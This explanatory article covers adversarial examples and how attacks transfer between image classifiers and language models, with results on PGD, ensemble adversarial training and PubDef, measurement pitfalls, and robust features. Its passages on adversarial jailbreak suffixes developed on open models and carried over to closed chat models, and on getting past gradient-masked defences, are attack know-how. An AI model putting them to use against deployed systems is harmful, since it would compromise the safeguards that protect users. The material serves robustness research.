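# How adversarial training and safety training affect the transfer of attacks between models

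## What does it mean for an attack to transfer between models?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) reproduce in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images, labelled the original correctly. After an attacker changed the pixels by amounts too small to see, the network labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence.

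Attacks of this kind often transfer, meaning that they also work on models other than the one they were made for. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a fair share of the images that fooled one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a separate set of images. Transfer matters for security because a company can keep its model's weights secret and still face attacks that someone developed on a public model.

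Training a model to withstand attacks can affect transfer in two ways. The trained model may resist attacks developed on other models, and attacks developed on it may be unusually likely or unlikely to work on other models. One effect can occur without the other, and telling them apart takes some care.

### Making an attack on one model and trying it on another

The model on which an attacker makes an attack is the source model (many papers say surrogate). The model on which the attacker then tries the finished attack is the target model. The panda picture comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and their method fits on one line:

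$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises it. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes shift the output by εmn, so in an image with many pixels, negligible changes to each one can add up to a large effect.

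ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel. Researchers usually quote it on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file, for example as 8 or 8/255. In the panda example, ε was about the smallest change that such a file can record.

Computing the gradient requires full access to the source model's weights, which makes this a white-box attack on the source. In a transfer attack, the attacker then gives the finished image to the target model as input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version in which the attacker sees neither the target's weights nor its outputs on trial inputs, and so cannot adjust the image based on how the target responds.

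With language models, the attacker usually wants the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, such as writing a phishing email. An input that achieves this is called a jailbreak. One kind of jailbreak is the adversarial suffix, a string of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) that the attacker appends to the request. The string often looks like gibberish to a human. The attacker finds it by running an automated search on the source model, again using gradients. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, call these strings triggers. The suffix transfers if a second chat model, given the same request and suffix, also writes the email.

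*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on images with attacks on text. A suffix that works on many requests corresponds to a single pixel pattern that works on many photographs, and in both cases the worry is that people can use openly available models to develop attacks on closed ones. The two cases differ in that a suffix has no natural size limit ε, since nobody expects it to be invisible. Success is also harder to determine for text, because someone has to judge whether a response complies with the request, whereas a classifier's label is plainly right or wrong.

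### What the defences train for

Adversarial training means training on attacked inputs so that the model handles them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work on images takes as its starting point:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

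The inner part finds the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss while keeping the change to every pixel within the budget. The outer part finds the weights θ that minimize that maximum loss, averaged over images and labels drawn from the data distribution D. Standard training, which uses only unaltered inputs, is the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. It starts from a random point within the budget, then repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves any pixel outside the allowed range back into it. (It is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) The training algorithm then updates the weights on the attacked image as if it were an ordinary training image. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues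 used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8.

How closely the training attack approximates the worst-case perturbation matters a great deal. A wide network trained on one-step attacks like the panda's classified 95.1% of one-step attacked images correctly but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones, because it had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step method produces. The same architecture trained on PGD attacks still got 45.8% right against a 20-step PGD attack, though its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. PGD cannot prove that no worse perturbation exists, but there is empirical evidence that it comes close to finding the worst one. When it was run from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

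Refusal training of language models differs from adversarial training in that the model learns from whatever harmful requests the developers collected. In one version, the developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests. Meade and colleagues describe a case that used only a few hundred of these examples. In the other version, preference optimisation, the training raises the probability of responses that people (or a model of their judgments) prefer. Neither version has an inner maximum, so the method itself doesn't search for the wording most likely to break the model.

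Circuit breakers, described in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), redirect the internal representations that arise when a model starts to produce harmful output. The training data consist of a harmful "circuit breaker set" and a "retain set" that preserves ordinary behaviour.

### Reading a source-by-target table

Attacks can transfer better from one model to another than in the reverse direction. In early experiments by Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, adversarial examples made on a network with two layers of 100 units fooled a 200-unit network 6.6% of the time, while examples made on the 200-unit network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. A grid with a row for each source model and a column for each target model shows both directions. A model's column gives its incoming transfer, which is how often attacks made on other models succeed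 against it, and its row gives its outgoing transfer, which is how often attacks made on it succeed against other models.

Mądry and colleagues measured enough combinations to fill such a grid. The figures below are the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the target got wrong under PGD attacks with a budget of 8, calculated by subtracting the published accuracy from 100. All the networks share one architecture. The source and target always started from different random weights, so every attack transfers between two separate networks, even when both were trained the same way.

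| Attack made on | Target with standard training | Target with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Source with standard training | 93.4% | 21.9% |
| Source with adversarial training | 28.2% | 42.3% |
| No attack | 7.3% | 20.6% |

Changing only the target's training isolates the effect of adversarial training on incoming transfer. Along the top row, the error falls from 93.4% to 21.9%. Changing only the source's training isolates the effect on outgoing transfer. Down the left column, the error falls from 93.4% to 28.2%, so in this experiment the defended network was a worse source of attacks on undefended networks. Down the right column, it rises from 21.9% to 42.3%, so the same network was a better source of attacks on defended ones. A statement about outgoing transfer is therefore of little use unless it specifies the target.

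Any diagonal comparison changes the training of both the source and target models, so the drop from 93.4% to 42.3% is not enough on its own to determine how much each change contributed.

Many published grids are also easy to misread because they use the same model as both row and column. Wang and colleagues report such a grid for two ResNet-50 classifiers at a budget of 4/255. PGD attacks made on the standard classifier fooled the adversarially trained one 0.4% of the time, and attacks in the reverse direction succeeded 5.6% of the time. The other two cells are white-box results, in which each classifier was attacked through its own weights: 100% for the standard classifier and 32.2% for the adversarially trained one. The drop from 100% to 5.6% in the standard classifier's column can't be attributed entirely to training, because it also reflects the change from a white-box attack to a transfer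 attack. A fair test of outgoing transfer needs a second standard classifier as the source.

### What can distort a comparison

The number in each cell is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two such rates supports a conclusion about safety only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which a medical journal would not accept. They find similar mismatches in well-cited work on jailbreaks, such as comparing a rate that allows one try per request with a rate that keeps the best of many.

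The most common mismatch in comparisons of transfer is that targets have different error rates before any attack. In the bottom row of the CIFAR-10 grid, the adversarially trained network already misclassified 20.6% of unaltered images. Attacks from a standard source raised its error to 21.9%, an increase of only about 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting the existing errors changes the second row even more. Attacks made on the defended source raised error by nearly the same amount on both targets, 20.9 points on the standard one and 21.7 on the defended one. The total error rates, 28.2% and 42.3%, make these attacks appear to transfer much better to the defended target. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on images that every system in the comparison classified correctly beforehand.

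The counterpart for language models is the refusal rate without any jailbreak. Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, Meade and colleagues found that the share of harmful responses before any attack ranged from 0% to 35%. With no suffix, the chat model Koala-7B responded harmfully to 32% of the requests in one set, while Llama2-7B-Chat responded harmfully to none. If a suffix brought both rates to 40%, it would have raised Koala's by eight percentage points and Llama2's by forty. Meade and colleagues therefore report the increase over the unattacked rate. They set negative values to zero, which hides any suffix that makes a model refuse more often.

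The choice of perturbation budget can make transfer results misleading. Adversarial training trains a model to resist perturbations up to a particular size, ε, and the protection may not extend to larger ones. The networks of Mądry and colleagues did as well or better at budgets smaller than the one used in training, but on handwritten digits their accuracy dropped sharply just above it. A defended target can therefore look strong or weak depending on whether the test budget is below or above its training budget. If an attacker may change every pixel by more than half its range, they can turn any picture uniformly grey, and the resulting errors are not evidence of anything two models have in common.

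Large perturbation budgets inflate transfer rates even between undefended models. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on one standard classifier and tested the resulting images on three others. At a budget of 16/255, the best attack fooled the targets 71.9% of the time on average. At 4/255, the best average was 14.3%, although that attack still fooled the source model 96.4% of the time. When the attacks had to produce one particular wrong label instead of any wrong label, the best average at 16/255 was only 11.7%. They conclude that much of the apparent transfer at 16/255 is just damage to the image.

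Sources are also hard to compare when a study enlarges each attack until it succeeds, because attacks on a source that is harder to fool end up larger. When Szegedy and colleagues did this, fooling their most heavily regularised linear classifier took an average distortion of 0.14, against 0.062 for a lightly regularised one. Transferred to the 100-unit network, the larger perturbations caused 48.1% error and the smaller ones 2%. The heavily regularised classifier may have been the better source, but its attacks were also more than twice as large. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) handles this by treating success as a function of distortion, so readers can compare sources at equal distortion.

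According to that paper, a measure of transfer should also reflect how useful the source is, regardless of the target's own robustness. Wang and colleagues pursue the same aim by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the target. This adjustment is sensible as long as the white-box attack is strong. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks. The trained classifier then had 17.9% error on one-step attacks computed with its own weights and 19.6% on attacks transferred from the undefended original. The ratio is above one, probably because the one-step white-box attack was too weak a baseline rather than because transfer works better than full access.

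With language models, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the results. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same responses from two Llama chat models under a suffix attack. The HarmBench classifier gave a success rate of 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found hardly any difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The HarmBench gap could well be chance. The moderation tool's gap came largely from flagging refusals as harmful text, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons. This error is a problem for studies of safety training because it counts refusals as successful attacks.

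### Whether to count attacks that failed on the source

Adversarially trained models are hard to attack, so when a study uses one as the source, many attacks fail on the source itself. Including those failures in the denominator of the transfer rate can reverse which source appears to produce more transferable attacks. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attacks on a hard source, where 10 succeed and 6 of those also fool the target. On an easy source, 90 of 100 succeed and 27 of those fool the same target. Assume for simplicity that attacks which fail on the source never fool the target. The hard source then has the higher transfer rate if only attacks that succeeded on the source are counted (60% versus 30%), but the lower rate if all 100 are counted (6% versus 27%).

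| | Hard source | Easy source |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Succeeded on the source | 10 | 90 |
| Also fooled the target | 6 | 27 |
| Transfer among successful attacks | 60% | 30% |
| Transfer over all attempts | 6% | 27% |

Among attacks that work on their source, the hard source's transfer rate is twice the other source's (60% versus 30%). Over all attempts, its rate is less than a quarter of the other's (6% versus 27%). Both calculations are correct. The rate over all attempts is how often attacks work on the source multiplied by how often working attacks transfer, which gives 10% × 60% = 6% for the hard source and 90% × 30% = 27% for the other. Defensive training of the source can raise one of these factors while lowering the other.

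Researchers use two measures of transfer, sometimes under the same name. For example, the glossary of *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" as the percentage of images that the target model misclassifies. The survey's section on evaluation defines it as the number of attacks that fool both the source and target models, divided by the number that fool the source.

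The better measure depends on the question. An attacker can test attacks on the source and discard the failures before sending any to the target, so 60% is the better guide to whether an attack that is sent will work. The 6% and 27% figures are better for comparing how many of 100 chosen images an attacker could get past the target using each source.

The 60% is also subject to a selection effect, because the ten images where attacks on the hard source succeeded are unlikely to be typical. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that roughly half of the source images it studied changed class for at least one model under noise not designed as an attack, and that these fragile images transferred between models at unusually high rates. If attacks on the hard source succeed only on fragile images, they will seem to transfer well regardless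 of what the source contributed. Comparing the two sources only on images where both attacks succeeded would remove most of this advantage, but it would leave at most ten images in the invented example.

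## Do adversarially trained image classifiers resist attacks made on other models?

Classifiers trained against strong, multi-step attacks resist most attacks made on another model, though less well when that model was also adversarially trained. Classifiers trained against weak attacks can look robust in white-box tests but still misclassify images that an attacker made using another model.

### Transfer between six kinds of CIFAR-10 network

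Mądry and colleagues built networks in two sizes, a small ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each size in three ways: on unaltered images, on one-step attacks and on PGD attacks. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each target misclassified under seven-step PGD attacks with a budget of 8. Every attack was made on one network and tested on another that was trained separately, as in the earlier grid, which covered only the small standard and PGD-trained networks.

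| Attack made on | Small, standard | Small, one-step | Small, PGD | Wide, standard | Wide, one-step | Wide, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 93.4% | 33.7% | 21.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 13.6% |
| Small, one-step | 28.4% | 59.7% | 21.8% | 20.4% | 48.3% | 13.2% |
| Small, PGD | 28.2% | 41.6% | 42.3% | 20.9% | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Wide, standard | 98.6% | 34.6% | 22.1% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 14.0% |
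| Wide, one-step | 48.6% | 73.2% | 21.9% | 48.7% | 100.0% | 13.7% |
| Wide, PGD | 24.4% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 20.3% | 28.4% | 35.8% |
| No attack | 7.3% | 12.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 12.7% |

PGD training almost eliminated the transfer of attacks from standard networks. Attacks made on a wide standard network caused a second wide standard network to misclassify every image, but they raised the error of the wide PGD-trained network only from 12.7% to 14.0%. Attacks made on networks adversarially trained with one-step attacks were no more effective against the PGD-trained network.

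The exception is attacks made on other PGD-trained networks, against which PGD training gave little or no protection. It made the target clearly more vulnerable only when the source and target were both wide. In that case, attacks from the PGD-trained source caused 35.8% error on the PGD-trained target and 20.3% on the standard one, increases of 23.1 and 15.5 percentage points over their error rates without an attack. When both networks were small, the increases were nearly equal. When their sizes differed, error rose slightly less on the PGD-trained target than on the standard one, by 15.2 points compared with 16.1 for attacks from small to wide networks, and by 14.2 compared with 17.1 for attacks from wide to small.

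Attacks transferred much less between two PGD-trained networks than between two standard ones. For wide networks, transferred attacks caused error rates of 35.8% and 100%, respectively.

Mądry and colleagues also conclude that larger networks are less susceptible to transfer, partly because attacks between two PGD-trained networks produced a lower error rate for the wide pair (35.8%) than for the small pair (42.3%). That difference arises because the wide networks made fewer errors on unaltered images. The attacks raised the error rate by 23.1 points for the wide pair and 21.7 for the small pair, so in this case the extra width improved accuracy on unaltered images but not resistance to transfer.

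Defensive training may reduce transfer partly because it makes the gradients of different networks less alike, so an attacker can learn less from one network about how to fool another. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their initial weights and measured the angle between their loss gradients for the same image. The gradients were somewhat correlated for standard networks but much less so for networks trained on one-step attacks, where transferred attacks also caused fewer errors. The experiment didn't include PGD-trained networks, so it can't explain why attacks transfer between them.

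### How one-step training misleads the attacker

White-box tests can mislead, as they did for the wide network trained on one-step attacks. Its accuracy was 95.1% under one-step white-box attacks and 90.3% on unaltered images, so the attack made the images easier to classify. One-step attacks made on a wide standard network reduced the trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, even though they were made without access to its weights.

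In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They studied an Inception v3 classifier that Kurakin's group had trained on one-step attacks. Multi-step attacks could fool it, but Kurakin's group had found that such attacks rarely transferred between models, and had concluded that the classifier should be safe from attackers who couldn't see its weights.

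Tramèr and colleagues tested this conclusion at a budget of 16. One-step white-box attacks raised the classifier's error from 22.0% to 26.6%, while one-step attacks made on four other networks raised it to between 35.2% and 36.3%. An Inception v3 with standard training reached 43.8% error on attacks from one of those four networks, so adversarial training had given some protection, but much less than the white-box result suggested.

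The cause is that one-step training has two kinds of solution. It minimizes the loss on whichever image the one-step attack produces. A network can achieve a low loss by classifying every image within the budget correctly. It can also achieve a low loss if its gradient near each image points in an unhelpful direction, so that the one-step attack produces a harmless change:

$$L(\theta,\, x_{\text{one-step}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

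The left side is the loss measured during training, and the right side is the loss under the worst perturbation. Researchers call the problem gradient masking because an attacker who follows the gradient no longer finds perturbations that would fool the network.

Tramèr and colleagues compared a one-step attack with an iterative attack on 1,000 images. On a standard Inception v3, the one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that the iterative attack found. On a version trained against one-step attacks, it reached 7%. The trained network had a larger average gradient than the standard one (0.17 against 0.10), so its loss was steeper near each image, but the gradient was less useful for predicting how the loss changed farther away.

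A small random change to the image got around much of this. When Tramèr and colleagues moved each image in a random direction before computing the one-step attack, the trained network's error rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that took two steps using the network's own gradients caused less error, 58.3%, so the gradients at the original image were a worse guide for the first step than random directions. Training on the randomized attack didn't solve the problem either. A network trained this way on handwritten digits classified more than 90% of images correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

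### What it means when a transferred attack beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker, who has full access to the network, can submit any image that a transfer attacker can, so the worst white-box perturbation is at least as damaging as any transferred one within the same perturbation budget. If a transferred attack causes more errors than the white-box attack in a test, the white-box attack has failed to find the worst perturbation, and the accuracy measured under it overstates the network's robustness. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers to test every defence with both kinds of attack.

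The comparison also reveals weak attacks on undefended networks. One-step attacks made on a wide standard CIFAR-10 network caused 78.7% error on an independently trained copy, while one-step white-box attacks on that copy caused 67.3%. The copy had no defensive training to distort its gradient, and a single step was just a poor attack. When a transferred attack beats a white-box attack, that is a reason to run a stronger white-box attack, such as PGD. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks failed completely against PGD.

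The PGD-trained networks pass this check. On the wide network, seven-step white-box PGD caused 50.0% error, while the most damaging transferred PGD attack in the table caused 35.8%. Passing is only weak evidence of robustness, because a network can resist every transferred attack tested and still have no resistance to an attacker who has its weights.

### Training on attacks from several fixed models

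As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacks made on other, already trained networks to the new network's training data. The weights of these other networks stay fixed. For each batch, the algorithm randomly chooses whether to generate attacks from the new network or from one of the fixed networks. Misleading gradients in the new network can't weaken attacks made on a fixed one, so the new network has to classify those images correctly to reduce its loss.

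To test the method, they used three networks that had played no part in training. They made five kinds of attack on each network and on all three together, which gave 20 transferred attacks. The table shows the error under the most damaging of the 20 and under a one-step white-box attack.

| ImageNet classifier | No attack | One-step white-box attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
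| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

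Ensemble training reduced the worst transferred error by about seven percentage points compared with one-step training, but raised the error on unaltered images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. It also made the gradients more informative. When training used three fixed models, the one-step attack reached 18% of the loss found by the iterative attack, nearly the same as for the standard network. This explains why the white-box error rose from 26.6% to 43.3% while the network became harder to fool with transferred attacks.

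The method barely improved robustness to stronger white-box attacks. Multi-step attacks and one-step attacks with a random start caused about as much error as they did on the network trained with one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for transferred attacks, but it applies only if future attacks are not much stronger on average than those used in training.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 faced stronger attacks in the NIPS 2017 contest on adversarial examples, where it came first among 70 defences in the opening round. It averaged 95.3% accuracy across the submitted attacks, compared with 97.9% on the unaltered images, which the organisers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr's team then released the model, so later entrants could use its weights to make attacks.

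The winning defence in the final round, which used a different method to remove noise from images, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case result came from a team that randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained model. This defence kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack, including attacks made with the released weights. The random alteration may account for much of that result, so the score doesn't show how much ensemble training helped on its own.

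Other early evidence supports the method. Tramèr and colleagues cite Xiao and others (2018), who trained a separate network to generate attacks and found that ensemble-trained classifiers withstood them on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, often better than classifiers trained on iterative attacks.

Attackers also began to design transfer attacks specifically for defended models. Gu and colleagues describe a 2019 method based on the observation that classifiers rely on different regions of an image, especially after adversarial training. The method searches for perturbations that still work when the image shifts by a few pixels. Because attacks have changed so much, the 2017 scores are better evidence about gradient masking than about how well a defence would work now.

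### Training only against transferred attacks

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who has its weights. A company that keeps its weights secret may not need this protection, which usually reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead trained classifiers to resist attacks made on publicly available models. They assumed the attacker could use any public model to create attacks but couldn't train a new model or send the target many trial images.

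They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses a source model and an attack method, and the defender chooses how to train the target. In a small example with four source models, they first trained four defended models, each on attacks from a different source. When both sides chose optimally among their options, the defender averaged 73.0% accuracy. A single model trained on attacks from all four sources got between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the source.

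The full method also uses few source models. Sitawarin and colleagues group public models by training method: standard training, two kinds of adversarial training (which limit the size of a perturbation in different ways), and training to cope with corrupted images, such as noisy ones. The defender picks one model from each group and trains on PGD attacks made on those models. The defender uses four source models for CIFAR-10, but three for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, because one kind of adversarially trained model was hard to find for those datasets.

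The method's evaluation used 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models, half of them robust, for a total of 264 combinations. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under the most successful combination.

| Training of the target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
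| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training both with and without an attack. It also worked against source models and attack algorithms not used in its training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% under the worst of all 264 attacks. On ImageNet, the drop was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Training against more source models raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point, which suggests that attacks from models in the same group have a lot in common.

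This protection depends on the attacker's access and resources. White-box PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%, although no transferred attack in the test had reduced it nearly that far. An attacker who could send 1,000 trial images for each attack reduced PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%, while an ordinary adversarially trained model kept 67.3%. Adding random noise to the images largely closed this gap. At the larger of two noise levels, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained model kept 78.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could train a private source model, which might get around the defence.

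### Current results on ImageNet

Studies of transfer still use such different methods that their rankings can conflict. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and concluded that the lack of a standard framework may have biased assessments of existing attacks. Two recent benchmarks reduce this problem by using a small perturbation budget of 4/255 and defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

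Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images and counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's answer. Their strongest pure transfer attack, made on a standard network, succeeded 90.1% of the time against a standard ResNet-50 but only 2.9% of the time against an adversarially trained one. Nine other transfer attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained model between 1.0% and 2.8% of the time.

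More recent defences combine adversarial training with larger networks, more varied training images and longer training. On four of these models, the ten transfer attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 1.1% of the time. AutoAttack, used in a white-box setting, succeeded between 26% and 28% of the time. Attackers who could query the target also did better than those limited to transfer. One attack that uses no source model, and only sends trial images to the target, succeeded about 9% of the time.

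A model that ranks high against white-box attacks may not resist transferred attacks as well. The model ranked second on the leaderboard combines a robust network with a standard one to recover some accuracy on unaltered images. Several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against older models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network is responsible, because the attacks were made on other standard networks and could exploit shared weaknesses.

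Attacks made on robust models work better against other robust models than attacks made on standard ones. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the standard source with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, one attack's success rate against Swin-L, a leading model, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Across attacks and robust targets, including attacks that also query the target, robust sources raised success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Publishing a robust model may therefore help attackers fool other robust models. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) argue in *Defense That Attacks*, based on experiments with 36 models, that robustness evaluations should measure this risk too.

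The most robust model isn't necessarily the best source of attacks on other models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under white-box AutoAttack and took one source model from each tenth of the ranking. Across nine attack methods, the correlation between a source's robustness and how well its attacks transferred to other defended models ranged from -0.5 to 0.5. With only about ten sources, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

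Wang and colleagues also measured transfer between four robust classifiers with different architectures, and PGD attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time on average. Against the robust ResNet-50, attacks from the other three robust models succeeded 6.8% to 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for attacks from a standard ResNet-50. White-box PGD succeeded more often than any transferred PGD attack against every target, so these classifiers showed no sign of the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues found.

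In these tests, whether attacks transferred less between robust networks than between standard ones depended on the attack. PGD attacks made on Wang's robust ResNet-50 fooled the other three robust architectures 4.5% of the time on average, while those made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled the standard versions 2.8% of the time. OPS, the attack that transferred best between standard models, succeeded 4.3% of the time between robust models and 14.3% between standard ones. Mądry and colleagues, who found less transfer between robust networks, allowed larger perturbations and used the same architecture for source and target, which made transfer between standard networks much easier.

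Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that attacks made on a well-chosen source model can do much more damage. Their best transferred attack reduced an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 63.0% to 36.2%. Djilani and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 from the same developers had 35.0% accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. If the models and attack budgets match, an attacker with the right public source did almost as well as one with the target's weights. One possible explanation is that the 12 robust sources Sitawarin and colleagues used included a close relative of the target, whereas Wang and colleagues tested transfer only between different architectures.

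## Why do the perturbations that fool a robust classifier look meaningful to people?

A perturbation that fools a robust classifier has to change patterns that still predict the class after any small change to the pixels. People seem to rely on many of the same patterns, which would explain why the perturbation looks meaningful to them. Several kinds of experiment support this explanation, but the overlap is only partial, and robust classifiers still disagree with people about many images.

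### What the perturbed images look like

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used PGD to search for the image with the highest loss within a large perturbation budget. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the original for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they had recognizable features of another class, and a person could often mistake them for members of that class. The pattern was the same for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad animal categories.

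On photographs, these budgets were far larger than the ones used in training. On the 0 to 255 scale, the CIFAR-10 network was trained with a budget of 4, while the pictures were made with a budget of about 32. For Restricted ImageNet, the budgets were about 1.3 in training and 64 for the pictures. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large can alter the true class of an image. If an altered picture of a dog looks like a cat, a network that labels it "cat" has arguably not made a mistake.

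The difference also appears without a large perturbation budget, in the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Shown as an image, an adversarially trained network's gradient follows edges and other visible parts of the object, while a standard network's gradient looks like noise. PGD follows the gradient repeatedly, so its patterns accumulate in a large perturbation. Researchers call gradients that match what people see "perceptually aligned". These gradients are also evidence against gradient masking, because an attacker can follow them to produce a convincing image of another class.

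Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied the effect in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. With one adversarially trained classifier per dataset, they generated new images, filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution pictures and turned one kind of image into another. In each case, they changed the pixels in the direction that raised the score of the desired class. Other methods for these tasks usually need a model built to generate images, but these networks had only learned to classify them.

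### Robust and non-robust features

The most influential explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

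$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

A robust feature remains useful even after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta\,\in\,\text{budget}} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. Adversarial training measures the loss after the attack, when non-robust features are misleading, so it discourages the network from relying on them. An attacker can fool a standard network with a small perturbation that changes non-robust features, but fooling an adversarially trained network requires a larger perturbation that changes robust ones.

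These definitions don't mention people, so they don't explain on their own why robust features should be visible to us. Tsipras and colleagues argue that people don't notice small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore those changes should have more in common with human vision. This is plausible, but two systems that ignore the same changes could still rely on different features.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

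If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, a network should be able to learn from them alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each image in a training set, used PGD to perturb the image until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with the new class. The perturbations were nearly invisible, so a person would see, for example, an ordinary picture of a dog labelled "cat".

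They trained new classifiers on these images with standard training, then tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
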